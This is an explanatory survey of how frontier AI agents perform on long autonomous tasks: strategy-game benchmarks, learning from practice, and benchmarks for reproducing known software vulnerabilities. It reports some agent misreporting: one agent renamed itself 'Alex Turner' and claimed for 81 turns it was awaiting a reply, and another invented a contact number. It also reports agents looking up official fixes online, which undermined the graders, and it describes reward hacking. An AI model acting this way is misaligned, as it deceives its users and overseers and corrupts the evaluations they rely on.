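# Frontier AI models at long autonomous tasks in strategy games, software security and coding

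## What it means for a model to do a long task on its own

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Frontier models are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text. People first used them mostly for single answers, but by 2026 they also had them work for hours or days towards one goal, such as playing a strategy game to the end, searching widely used software for security flaws, or changing a program across many files. The public evidence on how well the models do this comes from repeated tests under fixed conditions, reports of single achievements, and records of ordinary use. How much this evidence proves depends on what counts as a long task and what counts as doing it alone.

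### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or move a piece on a board by itself. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result as new text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For example, a user might ask why a program crashes when it starts. The software around the model combines this request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command or read a file. If the reply is a tool call to run the program, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back. The prompt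 now contains the error message, so the next tool call can request the file that caused it. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

The harness, often called the scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies tools, instructions and memory, and sets limits on time or money. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to finish.

Memory needs special care because the prompt grows with every action. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one query, counting both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use up this window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a problem that starts before the window is full, in which the model recalls each token less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

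Harness builders can work around the limit in several ways. In compaction, the model summarises the conversation when the window is nearly full, and the run continues from the summary. An agent can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them later. Claude, Anthropic's model, did this when it played Pokémon. It kept tallies over thousands of game steps, mapped the regions it had explored, and continued from its notes after each reset. The main agent can also give part of the work to a sub-agent with an empty window. The sub-agent might use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

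All of these methods discard information before anyone knows which details later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one remedy, which is to keep a complete log of the run outside the context window so that the harness can fetch earlier events. The article also shows that a harness built for one model may not suit the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its window, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful. A harness can also ruin a run by itself, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned a public collection of failed runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, after which the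 harness issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Three kinds of length

The length of a task can be measured by how long the model runs, by how many steps depend on one another, or by how many hours a skilled person would need to do it. These measures often diverge, sometimes widely.

The time a task takes can be much longer than the time an agent spends on the main work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The job took ten days, but the agent spent only about 45 minutes building and submitting the app. It then waited for Apple's reviewers, checking the queue at short intervals. The checking cost about $975 of the $1,000 total.

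An agent usually spends less time on a task than a human expert would. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, times human experts on its tasks and uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human time, at which it predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that this is not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares time horizons with how long agents work in practice. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours of human work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one stretch in a thousand passed 42 minutes.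 The Claude Code figures date from the winter of 2025–26 and reflect what people asked for and how often they interrupted, as well as what the model could do.

Counting steps has a different weakness, because a failing agent can take many steps without making progress. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent.

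A task is long, in the sense that matters most here, when its later steps depend on earlier ones. METR gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which it counts as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times". One could give each problem to a different person, and a mistake in one would not affect the others. When someone debugs a complex system, by contrast, each repair uncovers new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

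### Why length is hard

Suppose a task succeeds only if every step succeeds, and each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. Raising *p* from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
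|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically nil | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula behind the last column. If *p* is the chance of getting each step right, success falls to a rate *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. When *p* is close to 1, an improvement too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task that an agent can finish. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same reasoning to METR's data, measuring length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. By this reasoning, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

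The calculation assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that each step succeeds independently at the same rate and that the agent never corrects a mistake, but neither assumption holds in real tasks.

An agent that corrects its own errors is much more likely to complete a long task. If it errs on one step in 1,000 but corrects nine errors out of ten, only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Agents have got better at this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports, from a reading of failed runs, that newer models adapted to mistakes, whereas an early GPT-4 agent tended to repeat the action that failed. Yet the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the things leading systems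 struggle with. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the fatal error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in most of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that the information needed for a repair is often available, although a Claude model did the annotating, and a sample made up only of failures can't show how often agents recover.

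An agent's errors are not independent. If they were, all tasks of about the same length would have about the same success rate. When METR repeatedly ran a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent's chance of success evidently depends a great deal on which task it gets, even among tasks of similar length.

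A step's difficulty also depends on its context. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had a small open model work through chains of simple calculations, each using the result of the one before. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a chain of 48, it got them all right in 573 of 800. Follow-up tests indicated that most of this model's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the more there were, the more errors the model went on to make. The effect disappeared in models that reason at length before answering, so it may matter little for current frontier agents.

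A success curve can't show whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that a falling rate fitted METR's data better. Zhao's mathematics shows that this better fit does not establish that risk falls within a task. If each task had its own constant risk, high for some and low for others, only the low-risk tasks would still yield successes at great lengths, so the average curve would flatten exactly as it would if risk fell within every task.

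### Five questions about human direction

Announcements often describe an agent as having worked autonomously, or without human direction. Human direction covers anything people contribute to a run, so assessing such a claim means asking who chose the goal and the target, who built the harness, whether anyone stepped in, who picked the output to report, and who checked it. The App Store experiment is a good test case because Kapoor and colleagues published more about it than most experimenters do about their own work.

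The researchers chose the goal, as people usually do. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, according to a model that classified the transcripts. Choosing the target is a large part of some tasks, so an agent that finds a flaw in a file it was given has done less than one that also picked the file out of thousands.

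The researchers used a ready-made harness called OpenClaw and added a sub-agent that woke the main agent every five minutes. Setup took about eight hours of human work, and they fixed faults found in two rehearsals before the main run. The agent did build and publish an app, but saying only that leaves out the help it had.

People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash of the harness, and the fifth happened because the agent could not find login details that the researchers had given it earlier. Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth against the agent, and they admit that classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. A count of approvals can also overstate or understate how much supervision a model gets. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than beginners do, but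 also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

Selective reporting had little effect here, because the researchers did only one full run and reported it, but it can have a large effect in other experiments. An agent that succeeds in one run out of twenty has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent runs, and a report of one success would look the same as a report on an agent that never fails. Kapoor and colleagues write that in experiments like theirs, a single success under favourable conditions shows that something is feasible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

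Apple's reviewers approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and a screenshot had visible formatting errors. They also accepted a contact number that the agent had made up. The researchers discovered this only later, when they read the logs.

### Why games, security flaws and code

Strategy games, the search for vulnerabilities and changes to code are the usual showcases for long autonomous work. All three can require long chains of dependent steps, an agent can do nearly all of the work through text and commands, and people can readily agree on what counts as success. A game's rules determine who won or what the score was. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to crash it or gain access they should not have. A finder can demonstrate one by making the program misbehave in a way that others can reproduce, and the software's maintainers can confirm it.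 For code, researchers often use hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent does not see, to decide whether its code counts as correct. In working projects, an agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and the maintainers accept (merge) or reject it. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, and that it allows reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR also noted in its 2025 paper that agents struggled most where clear feedback was missing. Success in the three showcases is therefore weak evidence about long work in which nobody can easily tell whether it is going well.

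## Strategy games played many times under fixed rules

A single game shows little about how well an agent plays, because the map, the opponents and luck all affect the result. Researchers learn more from many games played under the same rules and with the same harness. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 307 games of Civilization V, in which each player leads a civilisation through hundreds of turns and can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. Each game had eight players, and seven language models competed with one another and with the game's built-in AI across the set. The results were published in April 2026, so all seven models are older than the frontier models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only one that people could not download and run themselves.

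### Who does what in Civilization V

In CivBench, the model sets the strategy, and the game's built-in AI carries it out by moving the units and managing the cities. Each turn, the model reads a text report on the game and chooses a type of victory to aim for, a technology to research and a policy to adopt. It can also set its attitude towards each rival and adjust 34 numerical weights, such as how aggressively to fight or how eagerly to found new cities. The built-in AI comes from Vox Populi, a modified version of the game that volunteers have worked on for more than a decade.

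Several of the same researchers had devised this division of labour for an earlier study. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vox Deorum* that a player can easily have ten cities and fifty units by the middle of a game, so asking a model about each one would be slow and expensive. Earlier agents that had to control everything also failed to survive full games. With the built-in AI handling the details, two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, survived almost every game they played. Across the study's 2,327 games, their win rates and scores were statistically tied with those of the built-in AI.

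That tie would mean little if good unit movement won most games regardless of strategy. CivBench therefore adds a near-random strategist, which picks technologies and policies at random and keeps the weights at neutral values, while the same built-in AI moves its units. Its results from 50 further games give a rough idea of how far a player can get with good tactics and almost no strategy.

### Estimating who is winning

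With eight players and one winner, a player of average strength wins one game in eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only 28 games, in which an average player would expect three or four wins but could get anywhere from zero to seven by luck. Measuring a model's strength by counting wins would therefore take many more games. One seat for Sonnet cost about $50 per game at list prices, and the models cost about $10,500 in total.

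Chen and colleagues got more information from each game by estimating every player's chance of winning at every turn. They collected 551 games, including some that the built-in AI played against itself, and trained several statistical models to predict the winner from the state of play. The inputs included how many technologies a player was behind the leader, how much food its cities produced, and how many votes it had in the game's world congress. The researchers tested each model on games that were not used to train it, and the predictions became more accurate as games went on. For the ratings, they chose a small neural network that compares all the players in a turn with one another.

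The game's running score for each player would have been much simpler to use, but it predicts the winner well only when somebody wins by conquest, because players who win by science, culture or diplomacy often don't lead on score. If one compares a random turn from an eventual winner's record with one from an eventual loser's, the loser has the larger share of the score about 17% of the time, and the neural network ranks the two wrongly about 13% of the time. The gap is modest on average because the score predicts conquest victories well.

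Trying to maximise the score can also lead an agent to make poor choices. The *Vox Deorum* paper cites an example from CivRealm, a study that used Freeciv, an open-source remake of Civilization II. Agents that learned by trial and error produced too many units, which raised their score in the short term but held back their long-term development.

The neural network also has limitations. It evaluates one turn at a time, so it can't take into account that a war has been going well for twenty turns. In 146 of the 551 games, the eventual winner was not the player who had looked strongest over the whole game, for instance because somebody completed a surprise science victory. The researchers adjusted those games so that the actual winner ranked first, and the ten highest ratings stayed in the same order without the adjustment. All their predictors gave similar rankings, but this is weaker support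 than it may seem, because the predictors were trained on the same games and mostly the same inputs.

### Turning estimates into ratings

For each game, Chen and colleagues averaged a player's estimated chances over all turns, giving later turns more weight. They then adjusted for the advantage or disadvantage of the civilisation the player was given. This gave each player a standing relative to the others in that game.

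They combined the standings from many games using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise comparisons. It gives each player a strength *s* and assumes that player A does better than player B with probability *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best match all the results. An Elo rating, as used in chess, expresses the same strength on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, the chance that A does better is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

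The built-in AI has a rating of 1,500. The highest-rated model, Kimi K2.5 with a briefing helper, reached 1,503, which is 164 points above the near-random strategist's 1,339. For that gap, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.41)), or about 0.72, so Kimi should have the better standing in about 72% of the games they both play. Its chance of winning such a game outright is much lower, because there are six other players.

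| Strategist | Briefing helper | Elo rating | Chance of a better standing than the built-in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | yes | 1,503 | 50% |
| Built-in AI | no | 1,500 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 1,497 | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | yes | 1,496 | 49% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | yes | 1,491 | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | no | 1,436 | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5 | no | 1,421 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 1,398 | 36% |
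| Near-random strategist | no | 1,339 | 28% |

Four combinations of model and harness matched the built-in AI, and none consistently beat it. The near-random strategist still did better than a competent one in 28% of games, which shows how much the unit-moving AI contributes. But with a short prompt, the models matched a strategy module that experts had refined for years. GPT-OSS-120B, which had tied with the built-in AI in the earlier study, was not among the four. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the later study used a finer measure, different controls and different opponents.

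The briefing helper is a second language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which reads the detailed reports on cities, armies and events and summarizes them for the strategist. It raised Kimi's rating by 67 points and Qwen's by 75 but lowered Sonnet's by 99. With that gap, Sonnet without the helper should place higher than Sonnet with it in about 64% of shared games. The researchers deliberately chose a weak, cheap model as the helper, so its summaries may have left out details that Sonnet could have used, but they didn't test this explanation. The results do show that a change in the harness can move a model from level with the built-in AI to clearly below it, and that the same change can help one model and hurt another.

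Sonnet's ratings also need caution because its two versions often competed for the same kind of victory. They played in the same games, and each pursued a science victory in nearly 90% of them. The version without the helper spent 65% of its time aiming for science, and the version with it spent 78%. Sonnet might do better against players who pursue other kinds of victory.

A rating's reliability also depends on the number of games played. Chen and colleagues recalculated each rating as games accumulated and found that some settled after 20 to 30 games, while others kept changing until 50 or 60. Without the helper, Qwen's rating started at around 1,550 and ended near 1,425, so it would have appeared stronger than the built-in AI after only the first few games.

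In the turn-by-turn records, the built-in AI changes the type of victory it is aiming for about 20 times a game, while most models do so between two and six times. The models usually switch when their estimated chance of winning is already below the one in eight that an average player would have. Chen and colleagues leave open whether switching late is a sign of stubbornness or of useful persistence.

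### Civilization VI, with the agent in full control

A different group gave the same name, *CivBench*, to a benchmark for Civilization VI, the next game in the series (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). A single agent plays against the built-in AI and runs everything itself, using 76 tools for actions that range from moving a unit to voting in the world congress. A game can last more than 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls. Each game took two to eight hours and cost between $31 and $229.

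Andrews and colleagues ran the games in April 2026 and had 23 usable ones. The agents won three. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro one of six, GPT-5.4 none of eight, and Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. With so few wins, differences this large could easily arise by chance, and the researchers decline to rank the models. All three wins came on the easier of the two maps. A game counted as usable only if it reached its natural end or the turn limit with complete logs, so the results can't show how often agents get stuck or break down.

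The agents also had more human help than the phrase "full control" suggests. Every agent received a playbook of over 200 lines, which the researchers had refined over ten games. It advises, for example, having two cities by turn 40 and checking every 20 turns how close rivals are to winning. Before the researchers had the playbook and the finished harness, only 4 of 19 trial games reached a natural end.

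The more informative results concern how the agents behaved. A human player sees the map, the score and various warnings without having to ask for them. An agent in this benchmark learns only what it requests through a tool. Andrews and colleagues measure how often it asks about the wider game with the proactive monitoring rate, or PMR:

PMR = calls that check the strategic situation / all calls except routine ones such as ending a turn

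PMR, the share of an agent's counted calls that check on diplomacy, rivals' progress and similar matters, ranged from 0.96% to 2.13%. The playbook required a check on progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the agents made one only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check at least 20 turns before the end would have revealed that a rival was close to winning. In eight of them, the agent made no such check during the last 20 turns.

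In the other 12 defeats, the agent did check and still lost, so more monitoring might have saved few games. The researchers don't claim that it would have helped. By that stage, a rival may be too far ahead to stop. The failure to check is still notable because the agents had the tool and an explicit instruction to use it.

The other measure compares what agents plan with what they do. At the end of each turn, an agent writes a diary entry that includes concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, such as "Found second city". RAG@10, short for reflection–action gap over ten turns, counts how many of these commitments the agent carries out within ten turns:

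RAG@10 = (commitments carried out + half of those partly carried out) / all commitments

If an agent makes ten commitments, keeps five and partly keeps two, it scores 60%. Despite the word "gap", a higher score means better follow-through. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.2%, GPT-5.4 63.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.8%. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raised the overall score from 57.7% to 63.4%, so most of the actions missing after ten turns were still missing after 20.

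These percentages come from 142 commitments in 13 games. A Claude model judged whether the agent had kept each one, and a researcher who independently judged 100 of them agreed in 92 cases. A more serious limitation is that the score counts sensible changes of plan as broken commitments, such as keeping a settler at home because an enemy army has appeared. Claude had the lowest score but two of the three wins, so this small sample gives no sign that keeping to plans led to winning. Still, the low follow-through and the missed checks together suggest that these agents didn't retain their intentions and instructions for very long. The benchmark has not been used to test whether newer models do better in Civilization VI.

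### Slay the Spire and programs built for one game

Such results can go out of date quickly, as other games show. In the single-player game Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, fights enemies by playing cards and adds new cards to the deck. Losing any fight can end the run, and early card choices determine which later fights the player can win. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) presents SpireClimb, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. By October 2026, the frontier models were winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

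Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, an article for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, reports that models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 struggle most in the second half of a *Slay the Spire* run at the highest difficulty, and that they die because they play too safely. A player who avoids dangerous fights early on also misses the rewards from them, which can leave the deck too weak for the end. If that is what happens to the models, they make their fatal mistakes long before they lose, much like the failed office and software agents that Wang and colleagues examined.

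A program built only for Slay the Spire does far better. A developer who goes by 8e9f trained a neural network from scratch for about a month on a desktop computer. *Amber Eye*, 8e9f's report, says the program won 90 of 100 games with one of the game's characters at a very high difficulty. That result is compatible with a true win rate between about 83% and 94%, well above 20%. The comparison is rough because the characters and settings may differ from Epoch's. The program also played about 13.8 million games in training, and it can examine up to 262,000 positions before each move.

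The same contrast appears in other games. In StarCraft II, a war game played in real time, the program AlphaStar reached grandmaster level by learning from an enormous number of games. Language models have done much worse at it. *Vox Deorum*, by Chen and colleagues, reviews earlier tests in which language models proposed sensible strategies and sometimes won easier full games, but also gave invalid orders and attacked the wrong targets. They could also take several seconds for each decision, which is a serious handicap in a real-time game. In Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in 2022. Cicero used a language model to negotiate but relied on a separate planning system trained for the game, so it was not a general-purpose model playing alone.

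The programs that reached the top level in these games were therefore specialists, and their success is poor evidence of what general-purpose models can do. A frontier model, by contrast, can start playing almost any game from a written description of the rules, but until recently it gained little from playing the same game again.

### Learning from practice

Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice by having them play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models' training is unlikely to have taught them good strategies. A model repeatedly plays the first five in-game days, in which it can reach up to 21 objectives. Each attempt would take an experienced person two to four hours. The model is told in advance that only the last attempts count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment. It can also keep notes,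 which are its only way to preserve specific details through compaction.

In the first results, published on 1 July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 attempts, far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but they did so from their first attempt.

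The report gives two reasons for the poor scores. First, the models lost too many cards to fatigue, a mechanism that removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets around 15 rounds in a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds, because they chased objectives without first dealing with nearby threats. Second, the models explored too little. Players choose a deck before they start, and the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst, yet the models tried only a few of the 32 basic types. Opus 4.8 tried fewer than much older models had.

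A strategy guide written by an experienced player didn't solve the problem either. The models reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives with it. They evidently had trouble applying good advice as well as working it out for themselves, although Epoch later saw a larger effect with a more detailed, step-by-step guide.

Over the following months, Epoch changed how it measures learning. A model now plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two attempts. In a separate run, it plays only twice and has to do its best immediately. The learning score is the first run's score minus the second's. If a model reaches 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it, its learning score is 3. This separates learning from general skill much better than the final score alone does.

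Learning scores in July were close to zero or even negative, which was accurate for the models of the time but no longer describes the frontier. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* records that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained between two and three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou adds results for even newer models and names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten attempts.

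The comparison with humans comes from an experiment in July and August 2026, in which 13 of 15 paid participants completed the task. They used a text interface much like the models' and had up to 60 hours. The best participant reached all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, frontier models have scored above the median participant on average and have occasionally matched the best.

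The comparison of learning is less exact. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI compares their last two attempts with their first two. They knew that the early attempts wouldn't count and may have tried less hard at them, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch read the records of their games and found that they had made an earnest effort from the start. Even so, "almost as much as humans" compares two somewhat different quantities, and the human one comes from only 13 people.

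GPT-6 Astra's results also led Epoch to change the rules. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the travel and fatigue management that the test was supposed to measure. Epoch considers this legitimate play, and the best human participant had used the same card. Epoch still banned the card in September 2026, arguing that the benchmark should measure more than the ability to find a single trick. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but finding the trick was a real achievement that the public leaderboard scores now leave out. Earlier models had used the card without seeing what it could do. Epoch re-ran three earlier models without the card and replaced their scores, but kept the old scores for the rest because its checks had shown little effect.

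The threshold for compaction also affected scores. Epoch tried an early and a late one. With the early threshold, at 250,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher than with the late one, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference amounts to between two and three of the 21 objectives, about what most frontier models gained from eight rounds of practice in October. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark at Epoch's request, concluded that the setup probably held the models back. It found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of strategy, and it suggested making the agents reorganise them regularly. Epoch refused because it regards keeping good notes during a long task as part of the ability it wants to measure.

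## Security tests built from known vulnerabilities

A search for security flaws has no natural end because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. Researchers therefore test agents on flaws that somebody has already found and repaired. They give the agent the old version of a program and ask for an input, such as a file, that makes it crash. Then they run that input on both the old and repaired versions. If only the old version crashes, the agent has triggered the flaw that the repair removed.

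### Fuzzing and sanitizers

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has continuously fuzzed open-source software since 2016. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. For each one, OSS-Fuzz saves an input that triggers the flaw and keeps testing the project until a repair works. This gives researchers a large archive of flaws with known triggers and repairs.

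Sanitizers are tools that detect memory errors while a program runs, such as reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. A C or C++ program can keep running after such an error, so a sanitizer adds checks that stop the program and produce a detailed report. When a test requires that report, an agent can't pass by describing a plausible flaw that doesn't exist. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that sanitizers are why all 112 flaws they reported to Firefox from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 turned out to be real.

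### CyberGym

CyberGym contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects in the OSS-Fuzz archive. The median program has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changed seven lines. An earlier study cited by Wang, Shi and colleagues found that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. The benchmark has four levels, each giving the agent more help than the last.

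| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code of the old version |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw, usually with its type, cause and approximate location |
| 2 | All of that, plus a record of where in the code the crash happens |
| 3 | All of that, plus the repair and the repaired code |

Published scores almost always refer to level 1, where the median description is 24 words long. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with that description and 3.5% without it, at level 0. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. An agent at level 0 that finds a different flaw usually gets no credit, because its input also crashes the repaired version.

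In the first tests, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the full set, at 17.9%. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with brief reasoning and 22.0% with lengthy reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later reached about 28%. Anthropic attributed the gain over the earlier results to a better harness, according to *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, an article from the security company depthfirst.

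Scores then rose quickly. *CyberGym*, a page that lists results for Claude models with one attempt per task, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially released only to selected organisations. The model scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the wiki page *CyberGym Benchmark*, which also lists 88.45% for MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several models. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports June scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work.

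The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is good evidence of progress. Both models attempted the same tasks, and the newer one failed half as often, a difference far too large to be luck on a test of this size. Gaps of one or two percentage points, such as those between the June models, could easily be luck, and could also reflect different harnesses.

### New flaws from an old test

CyberGym also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers when found. Nine came from runs in which the agents were trying to reproduce old flaws. In 759 cases, an agent's input crashed the repaired version of a program, so it had either triggered a different flaw or exposed an incomplete repair. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran these inputs on the latest versions, and 35 still caused crashes. After removing duplicates and analysing the causes by hand, they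 were left with the nine zero-days, which had existed for at least 969 days on average. They also found 18 incomplete repairs.

The other 25 came from a separate search at level 0, in which agents looked for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. The projects contained 1,748 programs that the agents could attack, so even GPT-5 found new flaws in only a small fraction of them. The model that did better on known flaws also found more unknown ones, but with only two models compared, this is weak evidence that the benchmark measures a useful skill.

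### SEC-bench Pro

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses larger and more difficult targets. It has 103 flaws in V8, which runs web pages' JavaScript code in Chrome; 104 in SpiderMonkey, which does the same in Firefox; and 137 in the core of the Linux operating system. The two JavaScript engines are difficult because they continually reorganise code to make it run faster, and many flaws appear only when an engine has reached a particular internal state.

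The agent is told which source files to examine, what class of flaw to look for and what type of crash to expect. It gets no description of the flaw, is not allowed to use fuzzing, and has 90 minutes. This is less help than CyberGym gives at level 1, but a security researcher starting from scratch would also have to choose which files to examine.

| Model | V8 | SpiderMonkey | Linux | All 344 flaws |
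|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 44% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved 61% of the V8 tasks it finished, while GPT-5.5 solved 48% of those it finished. Opus 4.6 may have finished mainly the easier tasks, so these results don't make it the better model, but they do show how much a time limit can affect a ranking. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, because safeguards blocked newer Claude models from doing this work through the service they had access to.

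The researchers also examined other ways of scoring. Counting any crash of the old version as a success would have been too lenient, crediting Opus 4.6 with 42 flaws in V8 instead of 23. A before-and-after rule that required the repaired version to finish without any error was too strict, and rejected 204 of 464 valid solutions across all the models. CyberGym requires only that no sanitizer reports a crash in the repaired version, so it probably rejects fewer valid solutions.

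SEC-bench Pro runs each input on the old, repaired and latest versions of the software, and a language model judges whether the crash came from the intended flaw. When the researchers checked the model's decisions by hand, 99.1% of the solutions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 97.2% of all valid solutions.

Agents with internet access could undermine any of these checks. In earlier runs, some looked up the official fix or downloaded the original input that triggered the flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs and 106 in later offline runs, although the later runs were also graded more strictly.

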